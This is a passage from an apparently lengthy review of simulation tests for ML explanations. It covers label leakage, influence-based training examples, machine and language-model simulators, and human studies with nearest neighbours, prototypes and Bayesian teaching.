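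The leakage test should also use the same kind of simulator as the main test. Hase and colleagues compared their simulator's leakage labels with their own on 600 cases. The simulator labeled 214 cases as non-leaking, but the researchers could name the output from the explanation alone in 87 of those.

### Whether prediction shows understanding

Suppose the explanation for a blocked message is the single word "blocked". Everyone who sees it will predict the output correctly, although it gives no reason for the output. A raw gain in prediction accuracy is therefore not enough to show that something is an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment. It replaced class names with codes such as "Class_0", so that simulators could not succeed just by solving the task, and compared several methods that describe the concepts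 a model uses internally. A dummy explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted class outperformed all of them.

The leakage adjustment cannot score the note, because every case leaks, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. Testing on new inputs works better, since a note about one message does not help with the next. But people can also predict new outputs from a feature that merely accompanies the cause. If every prize offer in the test contains a link, a reader who thinks the filter blocks prizes will do as well as one who knows it blocks links. A counterfactual test can distinguish the two readers by removing the link and leaving the prize.

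A complete record of a model's training, with every example, gradient and parameter update, would explain any of the model's outputs by Lewis's standard. But nobody could use it to predict anything, so its gain would be zero. An explanation can therefore meet Lewis's standard without producing a gain, though the gain still bears on whether the explanation is usable.

How usable an explanation is also depends on who reads it. A program might find a pattern in the training record that a person could not. In an automated test by Hong and Roth, the same explanations improved a weaker simulator's predictions about twice as much as those of a stronger one, which already predicted well without them. A measured gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the kind of simulator using it.

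People who can do a classifier's task themselves can predict its outputs accurately without understanding how it works. If a scan classifier is right 95% of the time, a radiologist can ignore the explanation, diagnose the scans and predict the classifier's output about 95% of the time. Subtracting the radiologist's baseline accuracy without explanations removes the effect of existing skill, but not the effect of skill that the explanations teach. A medical student who sees correctly labelled training scans may get better at diagnosis, and so at predicting the classifier, without learning how the classifier works.

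Including as many errors as correct outputs makes this strategy much less effective, because a simulator that always gives the correct answer would then score only 50%. But it does not remove every shortcut. Poché and colleagues balanced their test cases this way, and on several datasets simulators that saw only a task description and the class names still scored above 70%. Those simulators must have predicted at least 40% of the task model's errors, presumably because the same inputs are hard for both.

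Another control is to swap in an explanation from a different model. Mayne and colleagues took explanations that language models had written for their own answers and replaced each with one from another model that had given the same answer. The simulators kept roughly nine-tenths of the normalised gain. The difference was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, where the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with step-by-step reasoning. One model's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for that model and by an average of 18.2 points for other models. In both experiments, much of the gain therefore came from information that was not specific to the model being explained.

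The equivalent control for training examples would use a second model trained on the same data. For each test input on which the two models agree, the simulator would see the examples that most influenced the second model's output. If these helped it predict the first model as much as the first model's own influential examples did, the simulator would be learning about the task, or something both models learned, rather than anything particular to the first model.

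Defenders of simulation tests can accept that prediction and understanding don't always occur together. Hase and Bansal treat the ability to predict a model's new outputs as a sign that a person understands why the model produces them. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and note that researchers have no true explanation to compare it with. Researchers can still check every prediction against the model's outputs.

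Asking people whether they understand a model is easier than testing whether they can predict its behavior, but their answers are a poor guide. When Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. The ratings did not track the leakage-adjusted gain. Prediction therefore remains the most measurable sign of understanding, provided the test rules out shortcuts such as leaked answers.

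A failure to predict is harder to interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes simulation as a test of faithfulness and intelligibility together, so if examples don't improve readers' predictions, they may be the wrong examples, or readers may not understand them. An experimenter could tell these apart by training a model on data with a planted rule, such as a word that always decides the label. If readers miss the rule even in training examples that clearly contain it, the problem is what people can infer from examples rather than how the influence scores ranked them.

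## Experiments in which a second model plays the reader

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a second model as the simulator. Guo and colleagues used one in 2020 with training examples ranked by influence, and concluded that such examples can explain a model's behaviour. Later experiments with such simulators used other kinds of explanation but ran into problems that would also affect a test of training examples.

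### Fine-tuning a simulator on influential examples

Guo and colleagues used MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task model was BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT. The experiment had four steps:

1. Guo and colleagues trained the task model on the sentence pairs with their true labels. They trained the simulator on the same pairs, but with the task model's predictions as the labels.
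2. For a new test pair, they measured the simulator's loss against the task model's prediction. This loss is low if the simulator gives a high probability to whatever the task model answered, right or wrong.
3. They found the training examples that most influenced the task model's loss on that test pair. They then fine-tuned the simulator on one of these examples, which means that they trained it a little further on that example alone.
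4. They measured the simulator's loss on the test pair again. The more it had fallen, the better the training example counted as an explanation.

Guo and colleagues used 20 test pairs, ten that the task model had classified correctly and ten that it had classified incorrectly. For each pair, they tried five types of training examples: the most helpful, the most harmful, and random examples with each of the three labels. They fine-tuned on one example at a time, using ten examples of each type and trying each with 50 learning rates between 0.00001 and about 0.003. The learning rate sets how far a training step moves the parameters. In total, there were 50,000 combinations.

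"Helpful" and "harmful" here refer to the true label, so fine-tuning the simulator on helpful examples lowered its loss when the task model was right, and fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered its loss when the task model was wrong. Overall, influential examples affected the loss more than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can explain the task model's behaviour.

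The paper presents the results as graphs of the simulator's loss against the learning rate, one for each test pair. Each curve shows the mean over ten fine-tuning examples, with a band from the lowest loss to the highest. The paper doesn't report an average over the test pairs or how many outputs the simulator predicted correctly. The experiments had no human participants.

The simulator's loss can fall without changing the label it predicts. For example, if its probability for the task model's answer rises from 90% to 95%, its loss falls by about half, from 0.105 to 0.051. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues used helpful examples to correct a model's errors, the loss on one part of the HANS dataset improved but the accuracy did not.

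### Why the simulator improves almost automatically

The falling loss has a less interesting explanation than the one Guo and colleagues give. This alternative is an inference from their formulas, not a published finding, though an appendix to their paper supplies one step of the argument.

Fine-tuning moves the simulator's parameters against a gradient. Let s(z) be the gradient of the simulator's loss on the training example z, and s(t) the gradient of its loss on the test pair t, labelled with the task model's prediction. One step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η s(z), so the loss on the test pair changes by roughly

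**change in the simulator's loss = −η s(t)ᵀ s(z)**

The influence of z on t in the task model is −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z), which has the same form. The simulator's gradients replace the task model's, and the learning rate replaces the inverse Hessian. The two sets of gradients should be similar, because the simulator learned from the same inputs, and its labels differ only where the task model misclassified its own training data.

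In an appendix about correcting errors, Guo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on an example approximates retraining with extra weight on it, provided the learning rate is proportional to the inverse Hessian. Calculating the inverse at every step takes a lot of computation, so they suggest using a single number instead, which gives ordinary fine-tuning.

The line fitted earlier to points A, B and C had a slope of 4/3 and a loss of 0.056 on the test point. One gradient step on C, the most helpful training example, with a learning rate of 0.05 lowers the slope to 1.27 and the test loss to 0.036. The same step on B, the harmful example, raises the slope to 1.42 and the test loss to 0.087. The formula predicts loss changes of −0.022 for C and +0.028 for B, which are close to the actual changes of −0.020 and +0.031.

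When the task model is right, its prediction matches the true label, so the argument applies directly. By definition, a helpful example would lower the loss on the test pair if it had more weight in training. Guo and colleagues selected examples for this property, gave them more weight in a near-copy of the task model, and found that the loss fell.

The effect on the simulator is less certain when the task model's prediction is wrong. A harmful example raises the loss on the true label, so it takes probability away from that label. With only two labels, all of that probability would go to the label the task model predicted. With three, some or all of it could go to the third label, but the predicted label usually gains more because it starts with more. For example, if the simulator gives 60% to the predicted label, 30% to the true label and 10% to the third, and the true label drops to 15%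 while the other two keep their proportions, the predicted label rises to about 73% and the simulator's loss falls from 0.51 to 0.32.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator on the true labels, although the simulator is meant to match the task model's predictions. This choice also suggests that they were repeating the task model's training more than explaining its output. They used the true labels because these worked better in early trials. They explain that the task model was itself trained on true labels, so fitting to them replicates the process that produced it. Another likely reason is that the simulator had already learned the predicted labels for these same sentence pairs, so training on them again would have changed little.

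A person would not learn this way. If a training pair is labeled "entailment" but the trained task model classifies it as "neutral", a reader who predicts the model's output from that label will be wrong about the pair.

### What the experiment needed to know in advance

The simulator improved with helpful examples when the task model was right and with harmful ones when it was wrong. But a reader cannot tell which kind to rely on, because whether the task model was right is part of what the reader is trying to predict.

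In Guo and colleagues' sample, a simulator that always received helpful examples would probably have done better on the task model's ten correct predictions and worse on its ten errors. Measuring influence against the predicted label would avoid this, since the helpful examples would then favour the task model's answer in every case. But the experimenter would have used that answer to choose the examples, which is label leakage again.

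The random examples partly address this problem. If the task model answered "entailment", fine-tuning on almost any entailment pair might push the simulator towards that answer. If influential examples still work better than random entailment pairs, their label cannot be the whole reason. Guo and colleagues report that influential examples had a greater effect than random ones "overall", but give no separate figure for the random examples whose label matched the prediction.

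Even a clear advantage of influential examples over random ones could come from their larger gradients. A trained model fits most of its training data well, so a random example usually has a small gradient, and fine-tuning on it changes the simulator little. Influential examples tend to have large gradients because the gradient is a factor in the influence score, so they would change the simulator more even if their content had nothing to do with the test pair. Trying many learning rates helps somewhat, since a high rate can make up for a small gradient, but Guo and colleagues did not compare examples that moved the parameters equally far.

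They also had no control for similarity. Sentence pairs that resemble the test pair and have the right label might have lowered the loss just as much. This matters particularly because their method normally saves time by searching for influential examples only among the test input's nearest neighbours.

The experiment is still some evidence that the scores work. Scores computed in one network identified examples that moved a second network in the expected direction when it was fine-tuned on them. The scores could easily have been noise, because BERT violates the assumptions behind the influence formula and Guo and colleagues approximate the formula further to make it faster. If they had been noise, fine-tuning on the top examples would have had no consistent effect. The result therefore supports the premise that the listed examples matter to the output.

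The same paper tests that premise more directly for ten other predictions by deleting between 1 and 100 influential examples and retraining. On average, deleting helpful examples raised the loss and deleting harmful ones lowered it, though deleting only a few had a limited effect. Neither experiment shows whether a reader can infer the pattern the model learned. In the simulator experiment, gradient descent adjusted the parameters directly, so no inference took place.

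### Students that learn from a teacher's explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) designed a test that separates the explained inputs from the test inputs. They call the task model the teacher and the simulator the student. They compare explanations to the reasons an admissions committee might give for its past decisions. Good reasons would help an applicant who studies past applications and decisions predict what the committee will do with new applications, which don't have reasons yet.

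In Pruthi and colleagues' design, one student model learns from a set of inputs and the teacher's outputs, and another learns from the same set with an explanation attached to each input. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations, and the difference in their accuracy measures how much the explanations helped. Guo and colleagues describe their approach as similar, but they chose the fine-tuning examples for the same test pair on which they measured the loss. In Pruthi and colleagues' design, explanations help a student only if it learns something from them that applies to other inputs.

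The explanations in this study were highlighted words, and popular methods for choosing which words to highlight disagree widely. For film reviews, LIME's top 10% of words overlapped with those of the other methods by only 11% to 16%, compared with 10% for random selection. Pruthi and colleagues wanted a way to choose between the methods that didn't rely on how convincing the highlights looked. Of the seven methods they compared, attention weights and integrated gradients (two scores computed from the network's internals) helped student models most, while LIME and simple gradient scores helped least. The rankings of the methods were moderately to highly similar across different student models.

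Pruthi and colleagues found that the size of the gain depended on how the student used the explanation. In this experiment, human annotators acted as the teacher by marking passages in film reviews, and the student was a BERT model. One version of the student had to direct its attention to the marked words. Another had to predict both the label and which words the annotators had marked.

| Training reviews | Accuracy without explanations | Attention on marked words | Predicting marked words |
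|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 82.5% |

With 600 reviews, using the passages to guide the student's attention raised its score by 6 points, while making it predict the same passages lowered its score slightly. The 6-point gain halved when the number of reviews doubled. If an experiment with a model as the student finds no benefit, the student may therefore have been unable to use the explanations, or may have had enough data without them.

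A machine student can also benefit from an explanation that no person could learn from. For example, a student with the same architecture as the teacher could copy it perfectly from a complete list of its parameters. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by allowing only explanations that people can read and by using students with different architectures from the teacher's. Guo and colleagues' simulator, trained on the same inputs as the task model and updated by gradient steps on its original training labels, comes much closer to copying.

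Pruthi and colleagues did not test training examples as explanations, but their design could be used to do so. A student would learn from the teacher's outputs on some inputs, along with the training examples that most influenced each output, and then predict the teacher's outputs on other inputs. The main difficulty is that training examples are also extra data, so a student that gets five more labelled texts for every input would probably improve at the task whichever texts it got. The comparison student should therefore get the same number of examples, either random or similar to the input.

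### Programs that see what participants would see

The gap between machine students and people matters if the aim is to find explanations that people can use. Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), tried to narrow it by giving a program the same information that a study participant would see. Their method, SimEvals, trains the program on cases with known answers and tests it on new ones. Researchers can use it to screen many candidate explanations and run the expensive human study only on the most promising.

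Chen and colleagues compared their programs with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation on tabular data, for which they took both the test and the human results from Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two, they recruited 20 people per condition. In the counterfactual task, participants predicted whether the model's output would increase if one feature of the input increased. In the debugging task, they judged whether a model's training data contained a particular error, in which an average value had replaced some people's true ages.

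The explanations came from LIME, Anchors, SHAP, and a generalized additive model (GAM). Anchors gives a rule that is sufficient for the prediction, and SHAP divides the prediction among the input's features. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature and is simple enough to inspect directly.

| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
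| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Finding the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In the first two tasks, the programs in the table had 16 training cases, about as many as the participants saw. When the programs' accuracy differed greatly between explanations, people's accuracy generally did too. However, the programs and people reached very different levels of accuracy. In the debugging task, SHAP explanations contained enough information for a perfect score, but people who saw them in summary plots answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

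Chen and colleagues stress that SimEvals measures only how much predictive information an explanation contains. They do not treat the program's accuracy as an estimate of a person's, and they warn that small differences between explanations may not hold for people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, similarly concludes that simulated evaluation cannot yet replace people, whose decisions also depend on factors such as cognitive biases.

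The forward simulation result is also weaker than it looks, because the program was given an explanation of each input whose output it had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had no explanations for their test inputs. LIME approximates the model's output for the input it explains, so the program may have inferred the output from the explanation. This would account for its perfect score with LIME once it had 100 training cases.

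A follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), applied SimEvals to fraud detection. It found no statistical difference between three explanation methods, as did an earlier study of people. This agreement is reassuring but weak, because the comparison had limited statistical power and two small studies can both miss a real difference.

None of these experiments showed influential training examples to the program. An appendix to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* lists an earlier machine test of influence functions, in which a fixed rule flagged the most influential training examples as possibly mislabelled. That test measures whether the scores help with cleaning data and involves no prediction of the model's outputs. The appendix also notes that Pruthi and colleagues' machine results differed significantly from those of their own study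 with people.

In the debugging task, the program detected the data error only 63.2% of the time when it saw a single data point with its SHAP explanation. The detection rate rose to 84% with 10 data points and 99.8% with 100. Every data point came with a good explanation, but the error was a property of the whole dataset, so one point gave little evidence of it. A short list of training examples may likewise give little evidence of a pattern that a model has learned from thousands.

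### Language models as simulators

The programs in SimEvals have no prior knowledge of the world and learn only from the cases they receive. Large language models, by contrast, can read instructions and labelled texts much as a participant would. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a simulator in 24,560 experimental settings, for about seven dollars in total. They checked a smaller set of results with two of Google's Gemini models.

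The explanations described concepts, which are directions in the task model's internal representation that a list of words can summarise. The simulator read a description of the task, sometimes with an overview of the concepts that mattered for each class. It then studied example texts with the task model's outputs and, in some settings, the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicted the task model's outputs for new texts. It saw no explanations for these texts, because they could have revealed the answers.

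When GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. They replaced the names with codes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped. All three simulators ranked the methods for finding concepts in a similar order, with the same method first. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove people would rank the methods the same way. The simulators could also agree because they share a shortcut.

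In September 2026, Poché and colleagues returned to this method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They extended it to highlighted words and written justifications, and used four smaller open models as simulators. Simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, where always giving the true label would score 50%.

Adding explanations usually had little effect. With three of the four simulators, concept explanations raised accuracy by about one to three points. Written justifications did not reliably improve accuracy. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation, though for one concept prompt the difference was not significant.

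IMDB film reviews gave the clearest sign that the simulators were doing the classification task themselves. Given only the class names, every simulator agreed with the true label more than 90% of the time. Agreement with the task model stayed between 45% and 53%, whatever the prompt contained. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even where it disagreed, did not help and generally lowered the scores.

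The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. For one group of professional biographies, a poor method associated the class "dentist" with the absence of words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while a better one associated it with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators averaged 71.2% accuracy with both. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions, where labels such as anger and annoyance are easily confused and prior knowledge is less useful.

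Poché and colleagues caution that the simulators may have failed to use helpful explanations, or that the explanations may have contained little information that the simulators lacked. The largest simulator had about 15 billion parameters and none used extended reasoning, so a stronger model might make better use of the same explanations.

Replacing the class names with codes did not solve the problem, because it favoured the dummy explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted class. This explanation differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points when the real names were visible. With codes, the simulator could learn from it that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", and the dummy explanation beat the no-explanation baseline by 13.8 points and the best genuine method by 2.2.

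### Why labelled examples would face both problems

Neither study used training examples ranked by influence as explanations. A researcher could easily add them by putting the most influential examples and their labels into the simulator's prompt. The results would be hard to interpret whether the class names were real or coded.

With real names, the simulator can do the task from general knowledge. Labelled examples could make it better at the task, as the labelled scans did for the medical student, without showing it how the task model works. In a test set where the task model is wrong half the time, the same examples might have no effect or even make the simulator's predictions of the model worse, because they would draw it towards the true labels.

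When class names are coded, labelled examples would reveal what the codes mean. Three biographies of surgeons marked "Class_0" do this almost as plainly as the dummy explanation does. Random training examples would also reveal the codes, as would any study cases shown with the task model's outputs. Because codes are easier to decipher when the prompt contains more labelled texts, influential examples could appear to help only because they add to the number. Removing their labels would not stop the reader from deciphering the codes if the study cases already link them to recognisable texts, and it would hide what the task model was trained to output.

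A researcher could tell every simulator what the codes mean, but this would bring back the first problem. A sound test needs cases where general knowledge of the task doesn't help.

### A test that general knowledge cannot pass

One possible design, which combines parts of these studies with a new kind of test set, uses two task models with different planted rules. For example, both could be spam filters trained on mostly the same messages, with every message that contains a link labeled "spam" in filter A's training data and every message that mentions a date labeled "spam" in filter B's. The experimenter tests the simulator only on messages where the two filters give different outputs, and runs the test once for each filter.

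A simulator that classifies each message by its own standard of spam gives the same answer for both filters. Because the filters disagree, that answer matches exactly one of them, so the simulator's average score is 50%, however accurate its own classifications are. Predicting which messages are hard does not help either, because filters that disagree about a message cannot both be wrong about it. The class names can stay visible instead of being replaced with codes that the simulator would have to decipher.

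In each run, the simulator would study a set of messages with one filter's outputs, and then predict that filter's outputs on the test messages. The training examples would accompany only the study messages, as in the design of Pruthi and colleagues. The simulator might infer some of the rule from the study messages and outputs alone, so the baseline score can exceed 50%. The test would still need the matched random examples and nearest neighbours described earlier. Even random examples may reveal the planted rule, because it holds throughout the filter's training data. Two further conditions would be useful:

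- **Influential examples from the other filter.** These display the wrong rule, so they should lower the score if the simulator pays attention to them.
- **A written statement of the rule.** If the simulator cannot predict the filter even with this, its failure with examples says nothing about the examples.

The written rule would help with the uncertainty that Poché and colleagues could not resolve. If a simulator succeeds with the rule but fails with influential examples, it can use good information, so the examples must have failed to convey that information. The experimenter would also have to confirm that each filter learned its rule, for instance by adding a link to a message and checking whether filter A's output changes.

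The test needs many messages. At an accuracy of around 65%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 independent cases and about one point with 2,000. A small test could not reliably detect gains of one to three points, like those with concept explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting their results separately. The reversal with Llama shows why an average could mislead.

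Planted rules are simpler than most of what a model learns, so they would be the easiest case for influential examples. The same design could then use two filters that differ for ordinary reasons, such as being trained on messages from two companies. There would be no known rule to state, but a reader using only general knowledge would still score 50%.

If influential examples passed the test with a model as the reader, the test would have to be repeated with people. A language model can compare dozens of texts in one prompt, while a person may notice a pattern in five texts but lose track of it in 80. The gap can be wide, as in the debugging task, where the program scored 100% with SHAP explanations and people scored 67.4%.

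## What happens when people are shown the examples

Experiments on example-based explanations use judging tasks as well as simulation tests. In a judging task, people see the model's output and decide whether it is right, or whether the model is fit to use. The same examples can help people predict a model and make them worse at judging it. Suppose a spam filter blocks a genuine bank statement, and the explanation consists of three fraudulent training messages that look like bank statements. A reader may correctly infer that the filter will block next month's statement too, but the resemblance may also persuade the reader that the blocked statement was fraudulent.

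Most of the evidence from human participants concerns nearest neighbours or prototypes, which are stored cases that represent a class. No controlled experiment appears to have shown people influence-ranked examples and asked them to predict a language model's output. The closest experiment used influence-ranked examples, but with image classifiers and a judging task.

### Predicting a classifier from nearest neighbours

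In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 online participants to predict the output of a classifier that decides whether a photograph is about baseball. Most of the photographs that were not about baseball showed other sports. A neural network trained on general photographs turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, chose the label from these numbers. To find similar pictures, the researchers compressed the 4,096 numbers to two, mapped all 9,023 photographs, and took the four closest to each target. Because the map covered the whole collection, some of these neighbours may not have been used to train the classifier.

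Each participant saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label and then saw the classifier's actual label. In the first block, everyone saw only the target photograph. In the other two blocks, one group also saw the target's four neighbours.

| Block | Correct predictions out of 20, control group | Correct predictions out of 20, neighbour group | Neighbour group's accuracy in labelling the photographs themselves |
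|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 93.4% |

In the last block, the neighbour group made 1.5 more correct predictions than the controls, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, the classifier labelled 14 of the 20 photographs correctly in every block, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The neighbour group averaged only 14.3. If the two groups were similar in size and spread, the reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.2 for each average, so 14.3 is not clearly better than 14.

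The controls would have scored higher if they had simply used their own labels as predictions of the classifier's. They labelled about 98% of the photographs correctly, so this would have earned them nearly 14 points. They scored 12.8, presumably because they tried to guess where the classifier would fail and often guessed wrong.

People did learn something about the classifier from the neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately chosen many targets whose neighbours belonged to a different class. Participants improved most on photographs whose neighbours matched the classifier's answer, and tended to do worse than the controls when few neighbours matched. They seem to have treated the neighbours as votes, expecting the classifier to answer "baseball" for a football picture surrounded by baseball pictures. This rule was sensible because the classifier chose its labels from the same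 numbers that determined the map. It sometimes failed, probably in part because a two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between lists of 4,096 numbers.

This benefit does not come from the kind of label leakage that affects influential examples, because finding the neighbours requires the classifier's internal representation but not its answer. However, Glasgow and colleagues did not include a control condition with pictures that merely looked like the target to a person or to an unrelated network. Such pictures might have helped just as much, since many classifiers could mistake a photograph for baseball if it closely resembles baseball photographs.

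The neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. The neighbour group's accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to about 93% in the other two, while the controls stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of the neighbour group gave the right label, compared with 99% of the controls. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the pictures as the classifier did. That would be a serious drawback for someone whose job is to catch the classifier's mistakes, because the check only works if the person judges independently of the classifier.

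In their comments, participants who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier, while the controls wrote more about equipment and uniforms. One of the more successful participants had expected bats and gloves to matter, but came to think that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more to the classifier. A less successful one reported only growing confusion. Glasgow and colleagues did not test whether the classifier relied on fields and uniforms, so a participant with a clear theory could still have been wrong.

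### Prototypes and changed inputs

Hase and Bansal tested five methods, including prototypes, in forward and counterfactual simulation. Their prototype model stored 40 prototypes per class for classifying film reviews and 20 per class for predicting from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave each input the label of the closest prototype in its internal representation. A prototype is therefore a better candidate for explaining an output than an ordinary nearest neighbour, because the model uses the comparison with the prototype to produce the output. Participants saw the closest prototype, a score for the predicted class and up to six words or features that contributed most to the match.

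In counterfactual simulation, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: about 1 to 18 points). Accuracy before explanations averaged 63%. In forward simulation, prototypes lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but the margin of error was nearly 10 points either way.

In the counterfactual test, people could see the prototype while they made predictions, but in the forward test they had to rely on memory. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. If so, influential examples may also help people predict the model's behavior on variants of the explained input more than on unrelated inputs.

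One of Hase and Bansal's cases shows how a prototype can help. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its label for a version that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. The closest prototype was another lukewarm review, which criticised a film and then called it acceptable, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. Three of six responses correctly predicted that the label would stay positive before participants saw either this explanation or one from LIME, and five of six did afterwards.

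In another case, the model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the closest prototype praised a first-time director. No words were important enough to appear in the explanation, so participants could not tell why the model treated the two reviews as similar, or which changes would make them dissimilar. The model labeled the changed version of the review negative. A bare list of influential training examples leaves readers with the same problem, because it does not mark the features that made the examples influential.

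The gain from prototypes is weak evidence. It rests on 192 predictions, and the whole experiment involved only 32 undergraduates. Hase and Bansal also made 20 comparisons, testing each of the five methods on two kinds of data and in two kinds of simulation. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one on average.

### Examples chosen for what a reader will infer

Influence and similarity scores take no account of the person who will read the examples. Bayesian teaching does so by modelling the reader. The teacher prefers sets of examples from which a simulated reader would infer the model's output:

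**probability of choosing a set ∝ probability that the simulated reader, after learning from the set, gives the model's label**

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a standard image classifier, using a modified copy of the classifier to simulate the reader. Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, and predicted which label the classifier had chosen. In one case, the classifier had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". Participants who received the full explanation also saw two training images of barns and two of flagpoles, with heatmaps showing which parts of each image mattered.

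The classifier mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs in the test. The last column of the table shows the score someone would get by labelling every photograph correctly and assuming that the classifier gave the same labels.

| Photographs | Participants with no explanation | Participants with examples and heatmaps | Always expecting the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
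| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would choose the same label they would. The explanation weakened this assumption. People correctly predicted more of the classifier's errors, but they also predicted errors that it didn't make.

The explanation made people's predictions 6.4 points less accurate on correct outputs and 11.4 points more accurate on errors, so its overall benefit depends on how often the classifier is right. If people responded in the same way regardless of the mix of correct and incorrect outputs, these effects would cancel out for a classifier that was right 64% of the time. For one that was right 90% of the time, the explanation would lower the accuracy of people's predictions by about 4.6 points. The overall gain of 5.2 points therefore depends heavily on the large share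 of errors in the test set.

Label leakage may account for part of the gain. The teacher used the classifier's label to choose examples that would lead people to it. Showing two images from each category prevents people from copying the more common label. But if the chosen flagpoles look like the target and the chosen barns do not, people could correctly guess "flagpole" by picking the closer match, without learning anything that would help them with another photograph.

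The comparison also does not separate the effect of the examples from that of the heatmaps. Yang and colleagues ran 15 conditions with different combinations of labels, examples and heatmaps. Heatmaps helped people detect errors in familiar categories, while whole examples helped them predict correct outputs in unfamiliar ones. Someone who cannot tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from two pictures of each. That makes them better at the task, and therefore better at predicting the classifier's output when it is correct.

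### Judging whether an output is right

Digit recognition is a convenient judging task because people can read the digits without help. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people handwritten digits along with the labels a neural network had given them. One group also saw each digit's three nearest neighbours from the training set, and the other saw three unrelated digits with their labels. Everyone rated how correct the network's label was from 1 to 5.

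The neighbours did not reliably change the ratings of correct labels. For wrong labels, they raised the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in another. In a typical error, the network labelled a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were training images of 0s that looked like 6s. Ford and colleagues suggest that such neighbours make the network appear to be working consistently from badly labelled data.

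The effect is small, and people still recognised most of the errors, as the average ratings below 2 show. The ratings do not show whether people doubted their own reading of the digit or just found the mistake more excusable. Either way, the neighbours made errors look slightly more correct, which is the opposite of what someone checking the network needs. In the first experiment, people who saw the network make errors 30% or 60% of the time also rated its wrong labels as more correct than people who saw errors 3% of the time, although they trusted the network less. Seeing neighbours had no clear effect on trust.

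*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) applied the task to an unfamiliar script. In the study, 98 native English speakers judged the labels of 36 handwritten Kannada digits, half of which the network had misclassified. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw three training images chosen by a new method that favours typical members of the predicted class.

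The method first identifies the image regions that matter most for each class. It then builds a typical image of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all the training images in that class, and ranks those images by how closely they match the typical image in the important regions. The ranking formula does not include the digit that the network has just labelled, so that digit affects the choice of examples mainly through its predicted class.

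People who saw typical members gave wrong labels an average rating of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary neighbours. The two groups rated correct labels almost the same. The first group also judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% for the second, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. The likely reason is that a misread digit's ordinary neighbours are the members of the wrong class that look most like it, so they make the label seem right, while typical members make the mismatch easier to see.

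Ford and Keane had no group without examples, so their results do not show whether ordinary neighbours were better or worse than no examples. Typical members of a class also reveal little about why the network misread a particular digit. They work more like a reference sheet that lets someone who cannot read Kannada check the label against standard forms. This can help catch errors even if it explains nothing about the network.

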